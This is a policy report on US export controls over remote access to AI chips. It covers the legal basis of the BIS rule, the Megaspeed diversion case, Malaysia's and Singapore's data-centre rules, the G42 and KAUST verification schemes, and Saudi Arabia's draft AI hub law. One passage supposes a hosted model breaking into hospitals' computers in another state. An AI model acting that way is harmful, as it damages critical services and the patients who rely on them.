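The exemption gives American hosts an advantage over local ones in some of the fastest-growing markets for data centers. The US government has a reason beyond commerce to favor American hosts, because it can question and punish their parent companies at home. As a result, companies that are also subject to US authority may own more of the computing power in the host state.

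American hosts could lose this advantage. President Trump has talked about possibly restricting US companies' operation of data centers outside the United States. On November 27, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote that it was still unclear how these comments might become policy. Any such restrictions would affect the companies that the exemption now favors.

According to The Vanguard USA, the department also plans to watch for host countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or by adding names to the Entity List. The rule appeared soon after reports about Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer under US scrutiny (see the section on Malaysia and Singapore).

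### Whether BIS may regulate a computing service

The legal argument for the rule is that BIS has only added a condition to the sale of a product. Export law has long let the government require a license because of what a buyer will do with an item, and the government can tell buyers of US chips in advance that some uses need permission. On this view, the same authority covers renting out processing time and building a missile. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" in the rule.

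WilmerHale disagrees. The Export Control Reform Act covers commodities, software and technology, and none of these passes to the client when a Norwegian company rents computing time to a Chinese one. The rule therefore appears to extend BIS's authority to a service that foreigners provide to other foreigners. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to do this. A company challenging the rule could cite both BIS's old advice and its support for the bill.

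The government's case looks stronger for new chips than for old ones. A host that buys chips in 2027 has notice of the condition and can refuse to buy, while a host that bought them in 2024, under the advice then in force, did not choose to accept it. To apply the condition to those older chips, BIS relies on treating a new client as a new transfer of the chips. The Remote Access Security Act, if Congress passed it, would remove much of the doubt about future services but would not obviously make past services unlawful.

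WilmerHale notes that the rule never defines "remote access". Jones Day describes the restricted clients more broadly than the other firms do, including companies merely located in a restricted country or owned or controlled by people there. This would cover the Shanghai office of a German carmaker, while a test based on headquarters would not. The difference may come from the customer checks, which must cover any ownership or control from a restricted country, even though the license requirement depends on headquarters. BIS's web page on the rule links to the text and the reporting instructions but does not clarify either point.

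### Hosts and dangers that the rule leaves out

A Chinese company that wants 2,100 chips can still rent 700 from each of three unconnected hosts. Each host would then provide 11.2 million TPP and need no license under section 744.24. As with the training thresholds, splitting the chips this way would hinder training a large model but hardly affect inference. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves restricted clients from the rest. This is a reasonable way to comply, but it could also help a host stay below the limit.

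The rule also seems to leave out data centers in the United States. It controls exports and transfers abroad, and its summary refers to "overseas data centers". If a Chinese company rented the same 1,000 chips in Virginia, no chip would leave the country. For now, a foreign host may need a license for a service that an American host can provide at home without one. The Remote Access Security Act might cover this case.

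Section 744.24 covers clients from unrestricted countries only if they work for restricted companies. A criminal group with a registered company in an unrestricted country could rent all 4,000 of Ostler's chips. Ostler's ownership checks might reveal who owns the company, but the rule only requires Ostler to look for ties to restricted countries. The rule also doesn't cover small clients, though the calculation in the section on customer checks showed that ten chips are more than enough for a serious attempt at a break-in.

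BIS uses the license to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can use, which it measures in chips. It does not consider how safe a model is, and it doesn't ask which model the host runs, whether the host has removed the model's safeguards, how well it protects the weights or whether it reports intrusions. If Ostler served DeepSeek-R1 to hospitals in state C, the model's Chinese origin would not by itself matter, because the hospitals would be getting the computing power. Ostler would need a license, however, if DeepSeek rented 800 of the same chips to run the model for those hospitals.

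## Malaysia and Singapore: what two host states know and require

The US license only works if somebody knows which companies use a data center's chips. Malaysia and Singapore both have large data center industries, and new chip shipments to either country need US permission. When the rule took effect in November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry did not know which Chinese companies its data centers served. Singapore's parliament had passed a licensing law for data centers and cloud companies six weeks earlier, but the law does not require anybody to find out which companies use the chips.

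### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, bought Nvidia chips and rented out the computing power. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted chips to China. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Megaspeed's purchases totaled about $4.6 billion, based on Bloomberg's review of trade records, and that the company rented much of the equipment to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. The US Justice Department is criminally investigating Megaspeed but has not charged it.

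Megaspeed may have diverted chips by shipping them on to China, or by keeping them in Southeast Asia and letting a Chinese company use them over a network. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) describes both suspicions. Malaysia's trade ministry and customs are checking whether Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, re-exported any chips. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in the state of Johor owned by the Malaysian company YTL. If so, Alibaba could have used those chips without their leaving Malaysia, and a check for re-exports would not detect it.

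The companies deny wrongdoing. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. Alibaba calls the US action against its subsidiary "erroneous" and says the subsidiary never diverted restricted chips. YTL Power says it provides space, power, cooling and connectivity, and calls the claim that its data centers helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue". A colocation operator could honestly say this without knowing what its tenant's machines were doing, so YTL's denial doesn't establish what Speedmatrix did.

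On November 23, 2026, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. The department cited a "significant risk" that they could divert advanced chips to unauthorized users, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. No court has found that any of the seven did so. The Business Times describes their connections, drawing partly on Malaysian company filings.

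| Listed company | Where it is based | Reported link |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte Ltd | Singapore | The cloud company under investigation |
| Swiftdata Pte Ltd | Singapore | Megaspeed's parent company |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Pte Ltd | Singapore | Alibaba subsidiary that financed Megaspeed through Speedmatrix |
| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Malaysia | Megaspeed's subsidiary, which pledged its computer equipment to Apex |
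| MSFusion Sdn Bhd | Malaysia | Megaspeed's subsidiary in 2024; a Cayman Islands company owned it by 2026 |
| PT Megaspeed International | Indonesia | Megaspeed's subsidiary |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co Ltd | Thailand | Megaspeed affiliate |

In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The department did not list Megaspeed until 17 months after that, when the case had become a political scandal over a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. US officials suspect the former Megaspeed executive of spying for China. China calls this groundless, and the FBI reportedly found no evidence that she was an intelligence officer.

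Companies now need a license to supply the seven with items under US export control, and the department will normally refuse it. Chris McGuire, a former US official, thinks the listing adds almost no restriction on Nvidia's processors. Most of them are made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, and the department left out a footnote that would extend the listing to foreign-made goods. The department rejects this reading. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely supports the department, because a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. The dispute probably matters only for weaker chips.

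Neither side in that dispute claims that the listing switches off the machines the companies already have, but a landlord can do so. In April 2026, Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reported that Bridge Data Centres had replaced Megaspeed with another cloud company at its Malaysian site. Bridge, a private landlord, thus acted on the US suspicions seven months before the US government listed Megaspeed and the Malaysian government advised others to do the same.

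### What Malaysia's trade ministry could not say

After the US rule took effect, the newspaper The Star asked Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, about data centers' customers in China. He said his ministry did not yet have the details from operators, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable because operators had never had to disclose such information, most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, and colocation operators may not know who ultimately uses the computers in their buildings.

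These obstacles need different remedies. A statute can require disclosure and override confidentiality agreements, but a landlord cannot report what it does not know. According to the New York Times, YTL's customer was Speedmatrix, whose customer was Alibaba. If the ministry had asked YTL for a complete customer list, it would have learned about Speedmatrix, but it would have had to ask Speedmatrix about Alibaba.

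Malaysia's existing controls cover the movement of chips. In March 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips and ensure that servers reached their intended data centers. Malay Mail's *Malaysia to boost export controls following US scrutiny* (2025) connects the request to a $390 million fraud case in Singapore, where prosecutors had charged three men over servers that may have gone to China through Malaysia. Johari's predecessor, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said investigators had found no evidence that the chips arrived at the Malaysian data center listed as their destination. He formed a task force with the digital minister but warned that enforcement was harder than it sounded.

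In June 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry responded to reports that a Chinese company was training large language models on Nvidia chips in Malaysia. It said that servers with such chips were not controlled goods under the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, and that data centers could make their own commercial decisions within Malaysian law (Malay Mail, *Miti reviewing trade compliance*, 2025). The ministry promised to check whether anyone had broken local laws. But if the company had only rented the chips, it is hard to see which Malaysian law that could have broken.

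A month later, almost certainly in July 2025, Malaysia introduced a permit for exporting US-made high-performance AI chips or moving them through the country. The Business Times gives that date, and The Sun Malaysia's *MITI's AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres* reported on the rule that month, although The Straits Times dates it to July 2026 in its account of remarks by the digital minister. The Sun Malaysia quotes an investment bank's view that the rule would have "zero impact" on the country's data centers, since chips that stay in Malaysia need no permit. The ministry therefore learns nothing from the rule about a Chinese company that uses those chips from abroad.

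The authorities do have some information of their own. The United States counted three of the seven listed companies as Malaysian. The ministry replied that only two were, and that its investment agency had no record of PT Megaspeed International as an operator or tenant of a Malaysian data center. The agency therefore keeps at least some records of tenants, though these evidently do not cover the tenants' own customers.

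### The disclosures Malaysia plans

On November 12, a week before the US rule took effect, Johari announced that Malaysia would require data centers by law to report how much electricity they use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs) they import. GPUs are the chips that run most AI models. The Business Times' *因美国将部分公司列入黑名单，马来西亚将向数据中心发出警示* (2026), a Chinese version of its article on the blacklist, adds that they would also have to report each facility's location, operator and "hyperscale" (very large) customers. Of the 117 data center projects that Malaysia had approved, 55 were operating.

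Johari later clarified that operators would have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls. He also expects the ministry to collect customer information continually under the new requirements, but he has not said how far down the chain of customers it will ask.

Malaysia's digital ministry is drafting a Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill and expects to present it to parliament in 2027, if the government approves. Data centers that serve Chinese companies above the US threshold need their American license by February 17. Malaysia may therefore have no disclosure law in force by then, and its government would depend on what operators volunteer or what the United States shares. Tan recommends immediately setting up a secure, confidential reporting channel so that the authorities can identify the affected data centers without exposing commercial secrets.

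If Ostler, the invented host with 4,000 H100 chips in a rented hall, were in Malaysia, the ministry would probably learn about its chips, because they are subject to US controls. It is less clear who would report them. The landlord operates the building, but Ostler owns the chips and may have imported them. If the law required only the building's operator to report, the ministry would depend on what Ostler told its landlord.

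The ministry might also learn Ostler's name, if Ostler counts as a hyperscale customer. The announced disclosures do not clearly cover Ostler's clients in state C, and they do not include which model Ostler runs. If Ostler ran the same model on chips outside US control, it would have no GPUs to declare. The disclosures would help companies in Malaysia comply with American law, but they would be much less useful to a government that wanted to know which frontier models run on its territory.

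### Why electricity consumption does not give a chip count

Electricity may look like a good way to check declared chip numbers, because the utility measures it independently. But chips differ in how much they draw. Suppose a ministry knows that the AI chips in a data hall draw 7 megawatts (7 million watts) on average. The hall may contain an older type that draws 700 watts at full load, about as much as an H100, and a newer type that draws 1,000 watts. If *a* is the number of older chips and *b* the number of newer ones, all running at full load, the ministry knows only that

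700*a* + 1,000*b* = 7,000,000.

Many pairs of numbers satisfy this equation. The table assumes 16,000 TPP for an older chip and 36,000 for a newer one.

| What is in the hall | Number of chips | Power draw | Installed TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older chips only, at full load | 10,000 | 7 MW | 160 million |
| 5,000 older and 3,500 newer chips, at full load | 8,500 | 7 MW | 206 million |
| Newer chips only, at full load | 7,000 | 7 MW | 252 million |
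| Older chips only, drawing half their full power on average | 20,000 | 7 MW | 320 million |

The hall could hold 7,000 chips or 20,000. The number of chips is also a poor guide to computing power, since the hall with the fewest chips has more computing power than the one with 10,000. Even if the ministry knew the type of chip, it would need to know how heavily the chips are used, as the last row shows.

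A real meter reading is even harder to interpret, because it includes ordinary servers, network equipment and cooling. Engineers measure part of this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. If a building draws 10 megawatts, its computing equipment gets 8 megawatts at a PUE of 1.25 and about 6.7 at a PUE of 1.5.

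The US rule also concerns particular customers, who may account for a small part of a hall's electricity use. A Chinese company reaches the US threshold with 750 of the older chips, which draw about 0.5 megawatts, or 334 of the newer ones, which draw about 0.3. In the 7-megawatt hall, that is 7.5% or 4.8% of the chips' electricity. The electricity reading would not change if the operator moved those chips from a Malaysian customer to a Chinese one with a similar workload.

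Electricity records could still expose a crude lie about the number of chips. If an operator declares 1,000 of the newer chips, they can account for at most 1 megawatt, and an inspector can ask what uses the rest of the site's power. The operator may answer that ordinary servers use it, and the inspector would have to visit the site to check. To answer the question raised by the US rule, the ministry would need the model and number of the chips, matched against import records, and a list of who uses how many of them.

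### Singapore's three triggers for a license

Singapore has gone further than Malaysia in one respect: certain data centers and cloud companies will need permission to operate. Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on October 7, 2026, and every member who took part in the debate supported it. The details below come from the text introduced on September 8 (Parliament of Singapore, *Digital Infrastructure Bill*, 2026). The bill creates two kinds of license, and the conditions for needing one of them are different for data centers and cloud services.

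| License | Who needs it | Main duties | Do clients have to be in Singapore? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and resilience license, for data centers | Operators of colocation or cloud data centers designed for at least 10 MW of computing equipment | Secure the service, prevent interruptions, plan for recovery, report incidents | No |
| Security and resilience license, for cloud services | Providers with average revenue of at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore over the past three years | The same | Only revenue from users in Singapore counts |
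| Efficiency license | Operators of data centers designed for at least 3 MW, including most of those built for the operator's own use | Meet energy and water standards, report regularly, report changes of ownership | No |

The Bill calls the security license a "major foundational digital infrastructure" license. An operator may need both licenses. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) administers them and can refuse either one if granting it would threaten national security or go against the public interest. An applicant needs an office in Singapore and normally at least one officer who is a citizen or resident. IMDA would therefore have someone it could reach in Singapore even if the company's owners were abroad. State C has no such person in its dealings with Ostler.

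The government was mainly worried about outages. *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), from the digital ministry (MDDI), describes a cooling failure at a data center in October 2023 that disrupted banking for more than 12 hours and caused about 2.5 million payment and cash machine transactions to fail. The efficiency license instead helps the government ration new data center capacity, because land and power are scarce in Singapore. The government awarded 200 megawatts to four operators in August 2026, and it can now make license conditions of the investments and jobs that operators promise in return.

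About two thirds of Singapore's 70 data centers cross the thresholds for the security license, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. A company that operates without a required license can be fined up to S$100,000, plus up to S$10,000 for each day it continues after conviction. Most breaches of a licensee's duties or conditions carry a penalty of up to S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. The maximum for ignoring a written direction is S$100,000. After hearing from the company, IMDA can also suspend its license for up to a year or revoke it.

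Under the Bill, the minister sets the starting date. Companies already operating on that date have six months to apply, and those that apply in time may continue until IMDA decides. Much depends on regulations and codes of practice that the government has yet to finish. For example, the Bill requires licensees to report "prescribed" cybersecurity incidents, but the regulations will determine which incidents those are.

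### A host with rented space and foreign clients

If state A is Singapore, Ostler earns nothing from local users. Its 4,000 H100s draw 2.8 megawatts at full load, or about 4.2 megawatts if the other server hardware and the network add 50%.

Ostler does not need the efficiency license. The Bill defines a data center's operator as whoever has the most control over its operating, maintenance and environmental policies, and for the building as a whole that is Ostler's landlord. For the same reason, the landlord must get a security license for a 10-megawatt data center.

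Ostler does not need the remaining license, the cloud license, however large it becomes. A service needs that license only if it falls under section 7 of the Bill and appears in the Bill's Schedule. Section 7 applies to services provided from Singapore "to users in or outside Singapore" and counts disruption to businesses abroad, but the Schedule lists a cloud service only if it earns S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. Ostler earns nothing from them.

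Ostler would probably not need a license even if it had clients in Singapore. Besides infrastructure as a service, the license covers only platform as a service, where customers run their own applications on tools that the provider supports. It excludes ready-made software that customers use over a network, and sending questions to Ostler's model is much closer to using that kind of software. Ostler might need a license if it let clients install their own programs or modified models.

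The calculation for hosts that do offer a covered cloud service looks like this:

| Cloud revenue over the past three years | Average from users in Singapore | Cloud license? |
|---|---|---|
| S$2 billion a year, all from foreign clients | 0 | No |
| S$90 million, S$100 million and S$120 million from users in Singapore | S$103 million | Yes |
| S$40 million, S$70 million and S$150 million from users in Singapore | S$87 million | No |
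| Nothing for two years, then S$250 million from users in Singapore | S$83 million | No |

The last two rows show that a fast-growing host may not need a license for a while, because the average includes its early years. A business counts as a "user in Singapore" if it is incorporated or registered there, so revenue from a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary counts, but revenue from the parent company in Shanghai does not unless the parent is also registered in Singapore.

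A host with only foreign clients would face different licensing requirements if it owned its building. If Ostler grew and moved into its own 12-megawatt data center, it would need the efficiency license. It would probably need the security license too, because that trigger has no minimum revenue from Singapore and the Bill counts disruption to businesses abroad. A rival that rented its hall would need neither, even with the same chips and foreign clients. This distinction makes little sense for AI oversight, since the rival controls its model just as fully.

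A substantial AI host could also fall below the data center thresholds. At Ostler's figure for power use per chip, a building just under 10 megawatts could hold about 9,500 H100s without needing the security license. A building just under 3 megawatts would need no license at all and could hold about 2,800, more than three times the number that triggers the US license for Chinese companies.

Singapore could close much of this gap without passing another law. The minister can amend the Schedule by an order, which Parliament can revoke. The amendment could count revenue from foreign users or add hosted AI models as a separate category. But the government set the current thresholds to cover services whose disruption would badly affect Singapore, and all of Ostler's clients are outside Singapore.

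### What the licenses ask about clients and models

No duty or listed condition in the Bill requires a licensee to identify its clients, find out who owns them or report which AI models it hosts. The codes of practice for the security license may cover security, interruptions, recovery plans and the timing of incident reports. IMDA can order an audit of the licensee's compliance with these duties, but a data center could pass such an audit while a tenant ran a frontier model with its safeguards removed.

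Singapore does have one ownership check, which requires an operator with an efficiency license to tell IMDA within seven days of learning that someone has acquired or given up a stake of 5% or more in it. This rule would show Singapore who owns Ostler's landlord, but it would not have revealed who owned Speedmatrix, which was a tenant, or that Speedmatrix had pledged its equipment to an Alibaba subsidiary.

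The Bill could also help the state learn more about tenants' machines. It allows the government to set efficiency standards for computing equipment and makes the licensed landlord responsible for equipment that its tenants install. If the government uses this power, landlords will have to ask tenants which machines they have, and IMDA could then obtain something like an inventory of chips. The government intends to start with the efficiency of the building and to consult the industry before it goes further.

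Confidentiality agreements hamper the Malaysian ministry, but in Singapore a licensee cannot cite a contract with a client to refuse information that IMDA requests to check its compliance. When IMDA is trying to find out whether a company needs a license, however, the company may withhold information that a contract protects. This could be a problem for IMDA in a case like Ostler's, because the contracts may be the best evidence of what kind of service the company sells and to whom.

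IMDA has some room to demand more. It may attach "any conditions" it determines to a license, and a licensee that objects can ask IMDA to reconsider and then appeal to the minister, whose decision is final. A condition requiring customer checks therefore seems possible, although a licensee could argue that such checks have little to do with a law about resilience and efficiency. The condition would work reasonably well for a large cloud company. If IMDA imposed it on Ostler's landlord, IMDA would learn Ostler's name and probably little else, unless the landlord had to make its tenants check their own customers.

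In an emergency, the minister can order any person or organization to act, licensed or not, but only if the threat endangers the continuous provision of a licensed type of service. The order overrides contracts. If malware on Ostler's machines were about to take down the data center, the minister could order Ostler to stop it. If Ostler's model were breaking into hospitals' computers in state C while the data center kept running normally, this power would probably not apply.

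### How the two governments answered the United States

Malaysia's government chose to comply, and on November 24 the trade ministry announced that its investment agency would advise all data centers not to host, lease space to or serve the seven blacklisted companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. The advice went beyond the US listing, which mainly restricts what the companies can buy. Johari then conveyed a directive at a Cabinet meeting that Malaysian companies should not do business with the listed firms, according to *Malaysian Firms Told To Avoid US-Blacklisted Companies Over NVIDIA Chip Issue* on the technology site Lowyat.NET. Neither article names a Malaysian law that would penalize a data center for keeping a listed company as a tenant.

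Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" when asked about the new US license requirements. He expected the two governments to find common ground and said that Malaysia had not approved the shipments in question (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). Johari reminded operators that the rule was already in force, but his ministry was still waiting for clarification from Washington and had not issued an official notice about the rule. YTL said the rule did not affect its colocation business. The rule may not change YTL's own duties if its tenants hold the chips, but a tenant that cannot get a required US license may stop paying rent.

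In 2025 the trade ministry described Malaysia as neutral on unilateral sanctions but advised companies to follow other countries' export controls to avoid being sanctioned themselves. The statements of November 2026 are a firmer version of that advice. Malaysia has another reason to avoid a quarrel with the United States, since it is negotiating to keep US tariffs on its goods at or below 19%.

Singapore's position on the US rule is harder to establish. The Straits Times' reports on the rule and the blacklist quote Malaysian ministers but no Singaporean official, although three of the seven listed companies are in Singapore. The Digital Infrastructure Bill predates the rule and does not deal with export controls. In the 2025 server case, Singapore used ordinary criminal law. Police raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, and prosecutors brought fraud charges over the sale of the servers.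 That approach works if somebody lied about where the servers would go, but not if a company in Singapore truthfully told its suppliers that it would keep the chips and rent them to a Chinese client.

### Expected costs

CIMB, a Malaysian bank, expects Malaysia to lose more from the US restrictions than any other country in Southeast Asia. In its worst case, Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower. The bank assumed a six-month disruption to data center operations and the postponement of a quarter of the capacity under construction.

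This looks small for an industry that accounted for RM123.5 billion, or 35%, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. But companies have not yet spent that money, and much of it will probably go to imported equipment, which adds little to domestic output. Tan likewise expects closer scrutiny and some delays, but no lasting fall in demand for Malaysian data centers.

CIMB published its estimate on November 19, before the blacklisting. Lowyat.NET mentions reports that Nvidia has since told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four countries in the region, including Malaysia. If the suspension and the licensing delays together last longer than six months, the cost could exceed the bank's worst case.

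Local hosts would probably bear most of the burden of the new country license. Amir noted that Western companies dominate the largest data centers in Malaysia, and the American ones are exempt from the license. Their Malaysian competitors may face delays in getting servers for their clients.

During the debate on Singapore's licenses, members of parliament asked whether the new requirements would drive investment to rival countries, and whether older data centers would get help with upgrades. The government promised time to adapt and plans to accept existing industry certificates where it can. Singapore can set strict requirements because it rations capacity and does not want every data center it could attract. Malaysia, with 62 approved projects not yet in operation, has more to lose if investors choose a neighbor with looser requirements.

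## The Gulf states: operator agreements, approved auditors and foreign law in local data centers

In the Gulf, the United States has set conditions for individual operators before letting them have advanced chips, whereas Malaysia and Singapore are writing rules for all their large data centers. In May 2025, the United States made deals with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia that included strict security and reporting requirements for a small group of chip users, according to an article on Mondaq (2026). The two operators with the best-known arrangements are G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and KAUST, a research university in Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia has also published a draft law that would let a foreign state's law apply in some data centers in the country.

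An agreement with one operator can be much more detailed than a rule for a whole industry. The US program for validated data centers, which BIS has since rescinded, would have set common requirements for many operators. G42 and KAUST instead negotiated their conditions individually. The US rule of November 2026 requires a license for advanced chips sent to the UAE but makes an exception for approved entities, which also favors known operators there.

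### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42 runs AI supercomputers in several countries and uses a "Regulated Technology Environment" to control who can use its US-licensed chips and for what. The main public account of this environment is *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a paper by Alvarez & Marsal, a consulting firm with an interest in the subject. Members of the firm's team helped design G42's environment while they worked for another firm. The US Department of Commerce has since approved Alvarez & Marsal as the security consultant for KAUST's chips, and the paper proposes making such a role permanent. The firm discloses all this and asks readers to take it into account.

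According to Alvarez & Marsal, G42 developed the environment with the US and UAE governments, the US government validated it, and BIS has called it a model for future export licenses. The paper describes a general design for operators of this kind, drawing on G42 and KAUST, but it does not include the environment's actual rules, which neither G42 nor the two governments appear to have published.

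| Question | What the general design requires |
|---|---|
| Who may enter? | People who have passed identity and background checks and need to be there; biometric locks control the doors |
| Who may use the machines? | Users whose identity and affiliations the operator has checked beforehand, each for an approved project |
| What does the operator record? | Every piece of hardware by serial number, and continuous data on how people use the system |
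| Who checks? | An independent firm, from the design stage through daily operation |
| What happens after a breach? | The operator must escalate the matter and report it under procedures that the government has validated |

The design restricts network access as strictly as physical access to the building. It also restricts the export of weights that customers train on the machines and requires the operator to disclose its ultimate owners.

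G42's environment probably works in a similar way, because some of the same people helped design both. But an operator could say it monitors clients whether it records only how many chips they use or keeps every prompt. The paper describes G42's approach as more automated than KAUST's, which makes sense for a company with commercial customers, but it does not explain which decisions the software makes.

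The penalties for a breach are clearer because they come from general US law. A civil fine can reach about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq. An operator that unlawfully bought $500 million of chips could therefore face a fine of up to $1 billion. BIS has fined companies much less. Its $252 million penalty against a manufacturer in February 2026 was the second largest in its history, Alvarez & Marsal reports. The United States can also put the operator on the Entity List, and a criminal case can lead to prison.

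Alvarez & Marsal writes that the evidence for its approach is "operational" and points to the performance of KAUST's supercomputer and the quality of G42's models, including the Arabic language model JAIS 2. These results show that an operator can do good work under strict controls, but not that the controls work. The paper doesn't report how many users the operators turned away, how many suspicious jobs they stopped, or whether anybody got past the checks in a deliberate test, all of which one would want to know to judge the controls.

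### The outside consultant at KAUST

KAUST's supercomputer, Shaheen III, has a section with 2,800 Nvidia GH200 processors, each containing an H100 chip. According to KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East’s most powerful supercomputer* (2025), KAUST took ownership of them from the American manufacturer HPE in October 2025, "in full compliance" with the conditions of the US export license. At about 16,000 TPP per chip, the section has about 45 million TPP. At the utilization assumed earlier for Ostler, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than three years on this section. But if ten chips are enough to run a large model, the section could run 280 copies at once.

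KAUST has published more of its rules than G42. KAUST's *KSL Shaheen HPC Systems Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024), which predates the handover of the chips, admits three groups:

- authorized students and faculty of the university
- organizations from three listed tiers, and their nationals
- other organizations that the US government has specifically approved in the latest version of the export license.

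The terms exclude anyone on the US government's consolidated list of restricted parties and forbid national security work, intelligence work and weapons development. A separate policy for students, staff, contractors and visitors, KAUST (2024), bars users of another of the university's computing clusters from doing research that would breach an export license. KAUST thus turns the US government's conditions for the university into rules for individual researchers.

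According to KAUST's user guide, *Shaheen III GPU*, a researcher off campus connects to KAUST's private network, opens a virtual desktop with a password and a second form of identification, and logs in to Shaheen III from there. KAUST restricts access while a user is traveling in a country under a US arms embargo. Each user can have up to 64 chips and must justify a request for more.

Sixty-four chips have about 1 million TPP, one twelfth of the US threshold for hosts with Chinese clients. The 64-chip limit makes it hard to train a large model unnoticed. It does little to prevent misuse of a finished model, which depends more on how carefully KAUST reviews each project.

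A multidisciplinary committee has assessed computing projects at KAUST since 2009. Alvarez & Marsal writes that the university extended the committee's work to cover what the US license required, including controls on AI models, checks on the purpose of each project and rules for data.

The Department of Commerce approved Alvarez & Marsal as the "third-party security consultant" for these chips. In the firm's general design, such a consultant helps plan the controls, continuously checks whether the operator follows them, and reports its findings. The paper does not describe the consultant's daily work at KAUST, such as whether it reads users' requests or can stop a job. KAUST's user guide does not mention a consultant. There appears to be no independent account of the arrangement, so the public has only the firm's description of its role and KAUST's statement that it met the license conditions.

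Alvarez & Marsal wants the US government to make independent verification a regular part of its controls for the largest and riskiest deployments, with lighter checks for routine sales. It expects an operator starting from nothing to need 12 to 36 months to run at scale with verified controls. The cost would be a single-digit percentage of the program's lifetime cost, or between $10 million and $90 million for a $1 billion program, though only part of it would go to the outside firm. Alvarez & Marsal considers the main obstacle to be that few people understand export law, AI security and cloud computing well enough to do the work.

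Hosts could not build such controls from nothing in the 90 days they have to get a US license for their Chinese clients. The paper also acknowledges that KAUST and G42 had unusual advantages, including the backing of heads of state and years to plan.

Ostler, the imaginary host with 400 clients, would find it hard to copy KAUST's approach. A university can ask a researcher what a project is for, and a committee can read the answer. But some of Ostler's clients may be resellers, and Alvarez & Marsal concedes that use by a client's own customers is hard to observe in real time. An operator could inspect requests and answers, but this may conflict with its promises to customers and with data protection law. AI agents that call other agents and tools are even harder to follow, and Alvarez & Marsal says nobody has solved this problem yet.

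### Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

American requirements apply at KAUST's data center through the license conditions on its chips, while Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would allow foreign law to apply directly in Saudi data centers. The Saudi technology regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), published the draft on April 14, 2025 and accepted comments until May 14. Its announcement, CST (2025), says the law would attract investment and support "sovereign data centers" that keep services running and preserve control over data across borders.

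Under Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, a "hub" is a data center in the country, or a physically isolated and clearly marked part of one, as Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains. The draft creates three types of hub.

| Hub | Who can set one up | Whose law and courts apply | Treaty needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own exclusive use | That government's law, on terms that the two states agree | Yes |
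| Extended | An operator, for itself or its subscribers, with a foreign government's backing | The law of the foreign state that signed the agreement | Yes |
| Virtual | A provider based in Saudi Arabia, with Saudi approval | The law and courts of the customer's home state, for the customer's content | Not necessarily |

Under Saudi Arabia's draft law, a private hub would resemble an embassy, with "appropriate immunities and privileges" for its staff, premises, communications, data and technology (Pinsent Masons, *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*). Saudi Arabia and the foreign state would settle the details in their agreement. Saudi authorities could still intervene in an emergency, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025). The provisions for private hubs would also apply to extended hubs unless the parties agreed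 otherwise.

For an extended hub, the foreign government would have to guarantee that the operator follows the relevant laws and international good practice in data protection and cybersecurity. This would give that government a reason to supervise an operator outside its borders.

A virtual hub would give the customer's home state "exclusive jurisdiction" over the customer's content, provided Saudi Arabia had first approved that state for the purpose. The Saudi authorities would keep the right to act if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content could harm the kingdom or another state, or interfere in another state's internal affairs. Unlike most of the powers discussed so far, this one would explicitly protect people outside the host state.

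The Saudi Council of Ministers could end any of these arrangements to protect the country's safety, national security and sovereignty, or if the two states broke off diplomatic relations. Pinsent Masons reads the draft as keeping the hub protected for at least 120 days afterwards so that customers can move their data. Al Tamimi & Company applies the 120 days only to virtual hubs, and says the agreement between the two states sets the period for the other types. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* (2025) also distinguishes between types of hub, but describes 120 days as a maximum. A government that wants to rely on a private hub should therefore write the period into its agreement.

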